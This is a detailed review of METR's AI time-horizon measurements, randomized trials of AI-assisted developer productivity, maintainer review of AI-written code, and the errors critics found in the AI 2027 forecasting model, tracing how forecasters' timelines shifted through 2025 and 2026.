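The note first explains that the hours in a time horizon measure how long a task takes a person. An AI that succeeds is usually much faster, so a four-hour horizon doesn't mean that it can work alone for four hours, which is a common misreading. It also doesn't mean that people can hand over every task shorter than four hours, because some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. If the horizon doubles, the AI may need help half as often, but its mistakes will probably be more complicated and take people longer to fix, so the amount of automation doesn't double.

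The researcher also conceded that METR's choice of tasks could favour AI. METR mostly writes tasks that models can't do yet but might be able to do in a year or two, so it may select the kinds of work that AI is about to get better at. AI companies can also train their models on any task that software can grade. A benchmark of software-graded tasks will therefore overestimate how well models do real work unless its tasks are more realistic than the ones the companies train on, and tasks that realistic are hard to make.

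The note also discusses the human times. An ordinary average of the contractors' times would be about 25% longer than the geometric mean METR uses. Counting failed attempts would make the times longer still, while hiring top engineers from AI companies would make them shorter. The researcher thought that METR's choices were reasonable, but that different ones could have changed the horizons by more than 25%.

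The researcher also had no explanation for a result from SWE-Lancer, a benchmark made of freelance programming jobs with real prices. OpenAI had found that a job's price didn't predict whether a model could do it. This is strange because expensive jobs should usually take longer, and METR's method relies on longer tasks being harder for AI. Price may be a poor guide to how long a job takes, or length may predict difficulty less well in ordinary programming work than in METR's tasks.

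Extremely long horizons are also ambiguous. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to do a three-year project on its own, or only with regular feedback from a manager. None of METR's tasks involves going back and forth with a person, so METR can't tell from its data which is true.

The researcher still defended the long-run trend, in which horizons double every six or seven months, and the prediction that AI would reach tasks of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. That prediction now looks too late. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, and even if horizons doubled only every seven months from then, they would reach 167 hours in the first half of 2028.

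The note clearly responds to outside criticism, but it added caveats and did not change the method. A week later, when METR released its larger task suite, it acknowledged that it needed to define more clearly which kinds of tasks it wanted to measure. The new suite still consisted mainly of software tasks. In February METR gave the chart its own page, which now includes several of the note's warnings, such as that an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI could automate all jobs. Readers are much more likely to see the warnings there. Witkin had complained that METR promoted the chart as showing the length of tasks AI can complete, but there is no sign that his article led to the warnings.

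### Horizons in other fields

Rein told AXRP that METR concentrates on software because it is most worried about AI that can speed up AI research or carry out cyberattacks, because AI companies are also concentrating on software, and because software tasks are easier to grade. He accepted that the results might therefore overestimate what AI can do in fields that the companies have neglected.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) tested whether the trend held in other domains. The researchers ran almost no new tests and instead used nine existing benchmarks. They found or estimated how long the tasks take people, then fitted much the same kind of curve as before. Some benchmarks published only an overall score, which isn't enough to work out both the horizon and the slope of the curve, so the researchers assumed a slope of about 0.6, the average on METR's own tasks.

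METR found horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes for science questions, maths contests and competitive programming, doubling every two to six months, so its software results were typical of these fields. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate, about two years behind. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system, which METR assessed by a different method, doubled only about every 20 months.

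The method didn't work on some benchmarks. One model correctly answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give the model a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes. That figure reflects the questions more than the model's ability, since someone can often answer a question about a long video by finding one short scene. METR left these benchmarks out of its main comparison.

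The results support METR on growth and its critics on the length of the horizons. METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential, contrary to what Marcus reportedly expected. But an AI with a one-hour horizon in software might have had a horizon of about a minute when using a computer by sight. The evidence is limited. For the maths contest, METR's researcher estimated how long each question took partly from his own experience of sitting the exam. The data for every field except self-driving came from benchmarks, which tend to cover work that AI is about to master. The benchmarks included almost no management or nursing work, although these are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

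Epoch AI had made the same criticism by then, so METR may have been responding to it. But METR presented the study as a way to address a limitation of its own paper, and that is the best available evidence of what prompted the study. The horizons are now more than a year old, and many are surely too low.

### Developers with and without AI

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether AI helps with real work. They recruited 16 programmers who had each worked for years on a large open-source project, whose code anyone can read and help to write. The programmers listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do, which took two hours on average, and the researchers chose at random whether to allow AI on each one. Listing the tasks beforehand mattered because AI can make programmers look more productive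 by writing longer code or splitting the work into smaller pieces.

The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected a 24% cut in their time, and afterwards they thought AI had cut their time by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted savings of almost 40%.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The programmers were too optimistic about AI and knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complicated, the AI's suggestions were unreliable, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects. Three of these explanations resemble the critics' complaints about context and expertise. The researchers warned that AI could still save a lot of time on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

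The trial can't have started as an answer to the critics, because its data begin in February 2025, a month before METR published its time horizon paper. METR (2025) said in a progress report that one of its top priorities was tracking whether AI tools were speeding up AI research. Outsiders did comment on the design or on drafts, among them Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Ernest Davis, whose survey of AI benchmarks the paper cites on what such tests miss.

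METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported the results the following February:

| Group | Programmers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning programmers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new programmers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

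Both of the new estimates suggest that AI saved time, but both intervals include no effect. METR thought the true savings were probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One programmer finished none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. METR had also made recruitment harder by cutting the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Some programmers now ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so METR could no longer tell how long each task had taken.

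An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), found time savings of about 5% to 25%, depending on the programmers and tasks. The analyst also tried to adjust for the people and tasks missing from the experiment, using values deliberately chosen to favour AI, and got a saving of 20%.

The 19% slowdown is therefore a result about early 2025. METR believes that AI was probably helping programmers more by early 2026, but it has no reliable figure to replace the 19%. It decided to change the study's design and is considering shorter trials with better pay, set tasks, and having each person work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. Participants' behaviour forced this change. The first paper had mentioned that heavy users of AI might be less likely to take part, and the problem became much worse as people came to depend on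 AI.

### Code that passes the tests

The first trial left METR with two results that were hard to reconcile. AI models could do hour-long programming tasks on their own about half the time, yet they slowed experienced programmers down. METR's *Research Update* (2025) examined whether automatic grading could explain the conflict. Its researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The model's code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). But when the researchers read some of the code, they found none that a project could have used without further work. It often solved the main problem but lacked proper tests or was badly written.

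In March 2026 METR published a larger comparison using SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of real programming problems (METR, 2026). The Decoder names the research team as Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Becker and Rush. Four people who maintain three of the projects in the benchmark reviewed 296 pieces of AI-written code and decided whether they would accept each one, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

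Maintainers can be inconsistent or too strict, so the researchers also gave them 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. The researchers therefore treated 68% as a perfect score, so that an AI whose code the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. After this adjustment, the AI models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic grader, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The maintainers would not have accepted about half of the code that passed the automatic tests.

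This strongly supports the complaint that automatic grading makes AI look more useful than it is. The models may still have been capable of writing acceptable code, since they got only one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the work after a review. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the problems.

The gap between passing tests and writing usable code may be growing, but the evidence for this is much weaker and can't establish it. Models' scores from the maintainers rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than their scores from the automatic grader, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When the researchers included only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may be different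 for current models.

METR probably did both studies because its own results conflicted. It presented the first as a step towards reconciling the slowdown with the time horizons, and the second as an improvement on the first that used real maintainers instead of METR's own staff. It now mentions the drop in performance under human review beside its time horizon chart, as one reason long horizons don't mean AI can take over whole jobs.

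## Errors that critics found in the AI 2027 timelines model

The AI Futures Project published a forecasting model with AI 2027 in April 2025. The model started from METR's time horizons and extended their trend years beyond the data, which took a lot of guesswork. Two critics, Peter Johnson and a physicist who posts as titotal, found mistakes and weak assumptions in it, and fixing these moved one of the model's medians by more than two years. But the AI Futures Project rejected titotal's main objection and is now more confident in the assumption he disputed.

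### Two ways to date a superhuman coder

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, tried to predict when the leading AI company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 copies at that speed for every human engineer, using 5% of its computing power.

The simpler of the model's two methods, time-horizon extension, estimates how long the 80% time horizon will take to grow from 15 minutes, METR's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to the length required for a superhuman coder. Lifland guessed that the required horizon was ten years of working time, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic guessed a month and a half. Both assumed that horizons were doubling every 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's long-run figure of seven months and the faster recent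 trend.

They then had to decide whether the doubling time would change. Lifland gave a 45% chance that it would stay constant, a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that each would take 10% more. On the authors' central guesses, the doublings alone would take this long:

| | To Lifland's ten years (about 16 doublings) | To Jurkovic's month and a half (about 10 doublings) |
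|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 37 months | 29 months |
| Doubling time stays constant | 73 months | 45 months |
| Each doubling takes 10% more time | 168 months | 71 months |

The model adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough. It shortens the total to allow for AI speeding up AI research, and subtracts about another month because companies' internal models are better than their released ones. The code repeats this calculation thousands of times, drawing most inputs at random from ranges the authors chose. With Lifland's ranges, the median was August 2027 and the 80% range ran from October 2025 to 2039.

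The other method, benchmarks and gaps, starts from the date when AI will match the best humans on METR's RE-Bench problems. It then adds time for the differences between those problems and an engineer's real job. Lifland's central guesses were 18 months for AI to manage coding projects that take a person a month, three months to handle very large codebases, and six to work without ready-made tests or detailed instructions. He added about three months for handling connected projects and learning the company's specialised work, seven for becoming fast and cheap, and five and a half for anything he had overlooked. After the same allowance for AI speeding up research, the median was December 2028.

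Lifland trusted this method more because it treats each obstacle separately, whereas the simpler method has to cover them all with one very long required horizon. FutureSearch, a forecasting firm that supplied its own inputs, also praised the method in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* for being grounded in data and easy to break into parts. But its forecasters thought AI would need 18 months, not six, to learn to work without ready-made feedback, and their estimates for most of the other gaps were also longer. Their median was 2032. The same method therefore gave dates more than three years apart when different forecasters supplied the inputs.

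### Peter Johnson and the first revision

Lifland revised both methods in an update dated 7 May 2025 and credited Johnson with suggesting or inspiring all the changes, while noting that Johnson didn't necessarily endorse them. He also estimated how far each change moved the median:

| Change | Time-horizon extension | Benchmarks and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Treat diminishing returns to research more realistically | +13 months | +8 months |
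| Make acceleration likelier as horizons get longer | +5 | −1 |
| Add uncertainty about software's share of AI progress | +3 | +2 |
| Raise the starting estimate of that share from 50% to 55% | −1 | −3 |
| Update the forecast of growth in research staff | 0 | +4 |
| Update the forecast of growth in computing power | 0 | +2 |
| Add uncertainty about how quickly doublings shorten | +1 | +1 |
| Whole revision | +18 | +15 |

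The separate figures don't add up exactly because each comes from 5,000 random runs and could be off by a month or two.

The biggest change was to how the model treats AI speeding up research. The April model had not properly allowed for discoveries becoming harder to make as the easy ones run out. In the revised model, each doubling of total research effort to date produces the same amount of progress. If a field has taken 100 units of effort so far, the next step takes another 100 and the one after that takes 200. AI researchers still help a great deal, but much of their extra work only offsets the rising difficulty.

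The revision moved the time-horizon median from August 2027 to February 2029 and the benchmarks-and-gaps median from December 2028 to March 2030. The most likely year moved less, from 2026 to 2027 for the first method and from 2027 to a near tie between 2027 and 2028 for the second. Lifland named the critic and measured the changes one at a time, so the effect of this criticism is unusually well documented for AI forecasts. He did not announce the update, and titotal had written most of a much longer critique before the update appeared on the website.

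### A curve that reaches infinity

In June 2025 titotal published that critique, which was mainly about the superexponential curve, the one on which each doubling takes 10% less time. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. The second takes 5.4 months, the third about 4.9, and so on. The total time for n doublings is

6 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9) months.

If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, ten doublings take about 39 months, compared with 60 months if the doubling time stays constant. The total time for n doublings is 60(1 − 0.9ⁿ) months, which approaches 60 months as n grows. The superexponential curve therefore reaches an infinite horizon at 60 months, when a constant doubling time would have multiplied the horizon by about 1,000.

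The formula for when the curve reaches infinity doesn't include the starting horizon. With the model's doubling time of 4.5 months, this happens after 45 months, around the beginning of 2029, whether the starting horizon is 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. One Reddit user put 15 nanoseconds into the published code and found that the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026.

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues against changing the starting horizon alone. If doublings get faster as AI becomes more capable, earlier doublings must have been slower, so a much lower starting horizon requires a much longer first doubling. By that rule, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would need about 16 years for its first doubling and about 160 years to reach a 15-minute horizon, which removes the absurd result.

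This defends the curve well but doesn't answer all of titotal's complaint. The date at which the horizon becomes infinite depends entirely on the first doubling time and the 10%. The forecasters had estimated the doubling time from a noisy trend and picked the 10% by judgment, then used exactly 10% in every accelerating run. Zvi, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, defended much of the model but agreed that essentially all its inputs should have been uncertain. He pointed out that this would make both very early and very late dates more likely. Lifland had already added uncertainty about the 10% in the May revision, which moved the median by only a month.

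### The bug in the speedup

A backcast runs a forecasting model on past dates to see whether it agrees with what happened. titotal backcast the part of the model that represents AI speeding up AI research, which uses a multiplier where 1.1 means that software research goes 10% faster. The backcast gave a multiplier of about 0.6 for 2022, which would mean that AI tools were slowing research down. Jurkovic, however, had estimated that the tools of 2022 to 2024 made this research 3% to 30% faster. titotal concluded that the equation for the multiplier was bad.

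When the authors looked into it, they found that the code didn't do what Lifland had meant it to do. In his version, the multiplier starts at about 1.1 and reaches 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. Lifland wanted the *extra* speed to grow exponentially, from 0.1 to 7.5. The code made the whole multiplier grow exponentially instead, and that gives much larger values along the way:

| Progress towards a superhuman coder | Multiplier in the code | Multiplier Lifland intended |
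|---|---|---|
| −25% (in the past) | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| 0% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 25% | 1.83 | 1.29 |
| 50% | 3.06 | 1.87 |
| 75% | 5.10 | 3.55 |
| 100% | 8.50 | 8.50 |

Both formulas give the same values at the start and the end, so checking only those values would not reveal the error. Halfway through, however, the code had AI already tripling the speed of software research, whereas Lifland had intended AI to less than double it. Fixing this error alone moved the time-horizon median later by nine months.

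The write-up was too vague to show what Lifland had intended, so readers partly have to rely on his account. The original code offers some support for that account, since it stored the multipliers with 1 already subtracted, which would have been a strange choice if he had not planned to use them in that form.

The fix also brought the superexponential curve much closer to METR's past data. The AI Futures Project admits that this was largely luck, because it hadn't backcast the model before publishing it, and says that doing so would have exposed the bug. The constant-doubling curve now fits the three earliest AI models worse. The group is not very concerned about this because it had deliberately chosen a doubling time faster than the historical average.

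### Where the write-up and the graph misled readers

The benchmarks-and-gaps write-up showed a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, which projected that AI would match the best humans sometime in 2026. titotal found that the code never used this curve. It used date ranges that Lifland and Jurkovic had entered themselves, September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. titotal first denied that these ranges appeared in the write-up, then acknowledged that they did. The authors said that the curve had informed their guesses and that adjusting a fitted trend by judgment was reasonable. But they accepted that the text was unclear, largely agreed that the RE-Bench step had no point, and later dropped it.

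Critics also found that the steep line on a widely shared graph did not come from the model. The line ran through METR's data and reached tasks several years long by March 2027. According to the graph's caption, each doubling got 15% easier, whereas the model used 10%. An early version also left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, which fitted the line less well. Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, the blogger who had rewritten AI 2027 to make it more readable, posted versions with newly released AI models on or near the line. They presented these as support for the forecast, though Kokotajlo added that it was far too early to tell.

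The authors apologised for the graph. Long after the critique, they found that it also had a bug. They had meant to shorten the time for each doubling of the horizon, but had shortened the time for each doubling of its *logarithm*, which made the line climb too quickly in 2025. They argued that the graph had therefore understated their case, because the new AI models were further ahead of the actual timelines model's typical run than of the line on the graph. That argument is fair as a claim about how fast AI was improving. However, readers who saw new points land on a bending line could easily conclude that progress was accelerating, and the authors concede that those points were mostly evidence about speed.

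### From August 2027 to November 2029

Before these critiques, the AI Futures Project had offered to pay people who found mistakes in its work, and it gave Johnson and titotal $500 each. Lifland and Kokotajlo announced titotal's payment in a comment soon after the critique appeared. They admitted that the graph was unrepresentative and that one of their arguments for acceleration was wrong. They had argued that companies were now releasing models sooner after training, so progress was speeding up more than it seemed. titotal had shown that earlier release would instead make recent progress look faster than it was.

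The comment said the critique was not strong enough to move the forecasters' overall median significantly. It also said they hadn't had time to study titotal's section on research speedups, which contained the evidence of the nine-month bug, and probably wouldn't, because the section mostly concerned the original version of the model. The speedup seemed intuitively reasonable to them. Lifland later edited the comment to say that a significant shift was plausible.

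The full reply, which gives their views as of early December 2025, reports the combined effect of the fixes on Lifland's time-horizon model:

| | Median | Chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 model | August 2027 | about 55% |
| After all fixes | November 2029 | about 30% |

The May revision accounts for 18 of these 27 months and the bug for the other nine. Johnson therefore probably had about twice as much effect on this median as titotal did, although Johnson's criticism got far less attention. The forecasters had thought of a few of the smaller improvements themselves.

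The comment and the reply don't quite contradict each other, because the comment described the authors' overall views, which also depend on things outside the model, while the reply gives the output of one method. But the comment was too confident, since the authors hadn't yet examined the part of the critique that affected the numbers most.

The authors still reject titotal's description of the model as "bad", arguing that a 30% chance by the end of 2027 remains a serious possibility. They have added a disclaimer that the forecast relies heavily on intuitive judgment, and a note explaining the bug. The results table at the top of Lifland and Jurkovic's page still gives the dates from April and May, along with a link to the model that replaced this one in December 2025. The November 2029 date appears only in the reply.

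The 30% also depends on the disputed curve. In the first comment, Lifland estimated that without any built-in acceleration, the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 would be much lower, though still above 10%. He made that estimate before he knew about the bug, so the corrected figure is presumably lower.

### Does growth have to accelerate?

The past data can't settle how time horizons will grow. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's results, each with three adjustable numbers, and both fit about equally well. By 2030, one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves, without endorsing any, that put the arrival of superhuman coders anywhere from 2026 to never. A later reanalysis of METR's data, described above, had the same problem. The AI Futures Project liked this part of the critique and agrees that the recent speedup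 in METR's trend is weak evidence of acceleration. It bases its case for acceleration on two arguments about what time horizons mean.

The first argument is that an AI much better than people at every coding task, however long, would have an infinite time horizon. If such an AI can be built with finite computing power and finite improvements in training methods, the horizon has to rise from hours to infinity along the way, which no exponential curve can do. METR's original paper made the same point. The AI 2027 timelines forecast mentioned this argument in April without endorsing it, but its authors now rely on it.

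Whether an AI could have an infinite time horizon depends on what a horizon measures. Some people think of a task's length as its intrinsic difficulty, such as the number of steps it takes. There will always be tasks with more steps, so on this view no AI could have an infinite horizon. The AI 2027 forecasters instead measure length relative to humans, as METR does. An AI then has an infinite 80% horizon if it succeeds at least 80% of the time on tasks of every length that people can do, even if it fails at plenty of other problems. The forecasters also know of no intrinsic measure precise enough to extrapolate.

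When Lifland appeared on AXRP, the host, Daniel Filan, pointed out that the human-relative measure is complicated because METR times only the people who succeed. Suppose only one person in 10,000 can do a certain kind of task, and it takes them an hour. An AI that succeeds 30% of the time is far better than people in general, yet its 50% horizon is under an hour. An AI could therefore be better than humans at tasks of every length and still have a finite horizon. Lifland agreed that the definition mattered and said he preferred to imagine a person who always finishes eventually.

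He has also considered human coders working 100 times faster. If they could make 100 independent attempts at a task and recognise success, they would need only about a 2% chance per attempt to succeed 80% of the time. An AI far better than that would probably succeed at tasks of almost any length, so its horizon seems likely to end up infinite, or at least enormous.

But this argument shows only that growth must accelerate at some point. Horizons could keep doubling at a constant rate until shortly before AI overtakes people at everything. The forecasters accept that this is conceivable but think such a sudden change is unlikely. They give no comparable reason for acceleration to begin at a 15-minute horizon, as it did in the April model's superexponential runs.

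The second argument, which bears more directly on the timing, is that later doublings should be easier. Going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000 years to 2,000 mostly takes more skill at planning, dividing up work and correcting mistakes, and those skills apply to almost every long task. titotal doubted this, because AI learns from examples and there are far more tutorials for short jobs than for year-long ones. Zvi defended the argument, saying that anyone who can reliably sustain a project for a year has solved most of the problem of sustaining it for ten, especially an AI, which doesn't age.

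Lifland tried to quantify this intuition without looking at what the numbers would imply for the model. His comparison of tasks lasting hours with tasks lasting weeks implied that each doubling is about 7% easier than the one before. Between weeks and years, the figure was about 30%. He expects substantial acceleration to begin at horizons of weeks to months. By his estimates, the model's curve bends too sharply at short horizons and not sharply enough at long ones.

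Suppose horizons double every 4.5 months until they reach a working week, the next doubling also takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes 30% less time than the one before. By a rough calculation, the ten-year horizon then arrives after about 47 months, ten months later than on the published curve but more than two years earlier than with a constant doubling time. On these assumptions, titotal was right that the published curve was poorly justified, but acceleration could still bring the date forward by years, as the authors argued. The May revision moved partway towards delayed acceleration by making acceleration more likely at longer horizons. titotal found the delay bizarre, but it fits the authors' arguments better than a curve that accelerates from the start.

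In an AXRP interview published in August 2026, Lifland said he now puts the probability of superexponential growth at about 90%, twice his original figure. That probability alone does little to narrow the date, because superexponential growth includes very slight acceleration. If each doubling took only 1% less time than the one before, the ten-year horizon would arrive after 68 months instead of 73. Lifland called the difficulty of choosing the curve's shape one of the biggest limitations of the whole approach.

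His theory makes one prediction that could be tested with METR's data. If AI is becoming better at long tasks in particular, its success rate should fall less steeply as tasks get longer, so the slope β in METR's formula should shrink towards zero. Anyone checking this has to use METR's corrected figures, because a regularization mistake artificially flattened the slopes of the strongest models. Lifland said that the predicted flattening was "maybe not happening yet".

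## Why the AI 2027 authors' dates moved later and then earlier

Kokotajlo and Lifland make their own forecasts by adjusting a model's output for whatever they think the model leaves out, and they sometimes change their minds between one model and the next. Both men's dates moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. By November 2026, both thought AI would probably take over AI research in 2027.

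### Medians and milestones

The AI 2027 authors have given dates for several milestones. The AI Futures Project says a company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The April 2025 model forecast a superhuman coder, which was a slightly harder target. A company has a superhuman AI researcher when it would rather have that AI and no human researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers and no AI. TED-AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In 2025 the authors usually said "AGI", which the group now treats as TED-AI.

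Most of the 2025 dates below come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

| Forecaster | Date | Milestone | Median | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Jan 2025 | AGI | 2027 | Unchanged since late 2022 |
| | Feb 2025 | AGI | 2028 | Lifland and Jurkovic's benchmarks-and-gaps argument |
| | Aug 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | Broad agreement with Ryan Greenblatt's view |
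| | Nov 2025 | AGI | About 2030 | Progress somewhat slower than in AI 2027 |
| | Jan 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Followed the December 2025 model |
| | Jan 2026 | TED-AI | Dec 2030 | Followed the December 2025 model |
| | Apr 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Faster METR trend, newer AI models, shorter required horizon |
| | Aug 2026 | Automated coder | Nov 2027 | Estimates from coding speedups and revenue, and the pace of AI 2027 |
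| | Nov 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | Mainly METR's report on Anthropic |
| Lifland | Apr 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2030 | Early dates from the April model, moderated by other evidence |
| | Apr 2025 | AGI | 2031 | One year added to the superhuman coder date |
| | Jul 2025 | AGI | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and "downlift" |
| | Nov 2025 | AGI | 2035 | Early results from the AI Futures Model |
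| | Jan 2026 | Automated coder | Early 2032 | Model output, plus about 1.5 years |
| | Jan 2026 | TED-AI | Jan 2035 | Model output, minus about 1.5 years |
| | Apr 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2030 | Faster METR trend, newer AI models |
| | Aug 2026 | Automated coder | Jan 2030 | Estimates from coding speedups and revenue |
| | Nov 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | Mainly METR's report on Anthropic |

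Lifland's forecast moved by less than two years between January and April 2026. Comparing his TED-AI date from January with his automated coder date from April gives a misleading four and a half years, because the two dates are for different milestones.

The clearest sign that outside criticism affected the dates came in July 2025, when Lifland moved his AGI median later by two years. Only weeks earlier, he and Kokotajlo had doubted that titotal's critique would shift their overall median much. Lifland gave corrections to the model as one reason for the change and "downlift", METR's finding that AI had slowed experienced programmers down, as the other. The METR finding was new evidence about AI rather than a criticism of AI 2027, and Lifland didn't estimate how much of the two years came from each reason.

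Kokotajlo's median moved by about as much the following month, but he credited a conversation with Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research. Outsiders usually can't trace this kind of influence, and they know about it here only because Kokotajlo mentioned it in public.

### The AI Futures Model of December 2025

The April 2025 model mostly extrapolated time horizons by calendar date. Its replacement, the AI Futures Model, uses effective compute, which is the computing power used to train an AI, adjusted for improvements in software. If researchers can reach the same ability with half the computing power, effective compute doubles.

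A forecaster first estimates how quickly METR's time horizon rises with effective compute, and what horizon an automated coder would need. Kokotajlo initially put the required horizon at three years of work, at 80% reliability. The two estimates together give the effective compute required. The model then projects when a company will reach that level, given trends in computing power, the number of human researchers and the help they get from AI.

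The model estimates how much AI helps by combining the work of human programmers and AI agents into a total amount of coding labour. As effective compute rises, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks, which speeds up software research and makes effective compute rise even faster. Later stages also depend on research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running.

The forecasters redesigned the part of the old model that contained the bug titotal found. The new model calculates the speedup from the tasks AI can do, though the forecasters still have to guess how hard those tasks are.

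The new model put full coding automation about three to five years later than the old one. The group said the main reason was that it now expected AI to speed up research less before coding is fully automated. It also lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping when AI 2027 came out.

However, much of the gap predated the redesign. In January 2026, Lifland's median for an automated coder was early 2032, about a year and a half later than his version of the model gave, which puts the model's own date around the second half of 2030. The old model's simpler method originally gave a median of August 2027, about three years earlier, but after the authors corrected it, the same method gave November 2029, less than a year earlier. By this rough comparison, the corrections that Johnson and titotal prompted account for most of the three years. The redesign added somewhat more delay than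 the dates suggest, because the new model's date is for an automated coder, which is an easier target than the old model's superhuman coder.

Lifland added the year and a half partly in case the model contained mistakes nobody had found. He had done the same in April 2025 and later said he was glad he had. For TED-AI, he moved the model's date earlier because the model doesn't account for the possibility that AI will automate hardware research and much of the wider economy.

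### Headlines about a delay

Several newspapers reported the new model as a retreat. The *Guardian*'s headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project replied that the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* had compared the old mode, 2027, with either Kokotajlo's new median or the date the model gives when every input is set to its median. The latter date can differ noticeably from the median of all the model's runs.

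The newspapers were right that the dates had moved later, but comparing a mode of 2027 with a median of December 2030 made the change look like almost four years. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved only between two and three years, from 2028 to December 2030.

The same four papers also gave the impression that the dates on the model's website were Kokotajlo's. The site used Lifland's inputs by default, and his dates were later than Kokotajlo's. This was in the site's explanatory text, but a reporter could easily have missed it.

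Some articles also wrongly implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. The subtitle of the launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, was "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". But the scenario had a year in its title, and the authors conceded that they hadn't displayed their old medians or their new mode very prominently. They added a paragraph about their uncertainty to the scenario's foreword and made Kokotajlo's inputs the website's default. Neither change affected a forecast, but they said the second was meant to reduce confusion, so the evidence that these misreadings changed the group's practice is stronger than it is for many technical criticisms.

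### April 2026 and the faster METR trend

Three months later, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland each moved their medians for both the automated coder and TED-AI about a year and a half earlier. That put the TED-AI median at around mid-2029 for Kokotajlo and mid-2033 for Lifland.

Most of the reasons for the earlier dates involved METR. The forecasters switched to METR's enlarged task suite, added results for three new AI models and shortened their estimates of how long time horizons currently take to double. Kokotajlo lowered his from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

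Of Kokotajlo's changes, the shorter doubling time matters most. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of a little over an hour, about 12 doublings short of three working years. Shortening every doubling from 5.5 months to 4 saves about a year and a half. Cutting the requirement from three working years to one then saves another six months. The savings are smaller in the full model, because progress speeds up along the way, but the doubling time still matters more.

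The April move is therefore open to the criticisms of METR's data. METR's enlarged task suite had made the recent trend steeper, so the group's shorter doubling time may partly reflect which tasks METR chose. The group also had other evidence, including the rapid growth of Claude Code, whose annualized revenue had passed $2.5 billion by early February.

### Coding uplift and revenue

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had written in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that using time horizons had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need or how sharply the trend will accelerate. Others, including titotal, had already made much the same complaints.

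The group added two other ways of estimating the effective compute an automated coder needs. The one it trusts most uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the authors track uplift minus 1 and assume that it grows exponentially. The time until an automated coder is then

D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1)),

where u is today's uplift, U is the uplift an automated coder would provide and D is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's central guesses were 2 for u, 20 for U and five months for D. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The first row of this table is his result, and the others apply the same formula to different inputs:

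| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2029 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |

The results differ by less than two years, but different assumptions about time horizons can move the date by decades. In this respect, the new method answers the criticism.

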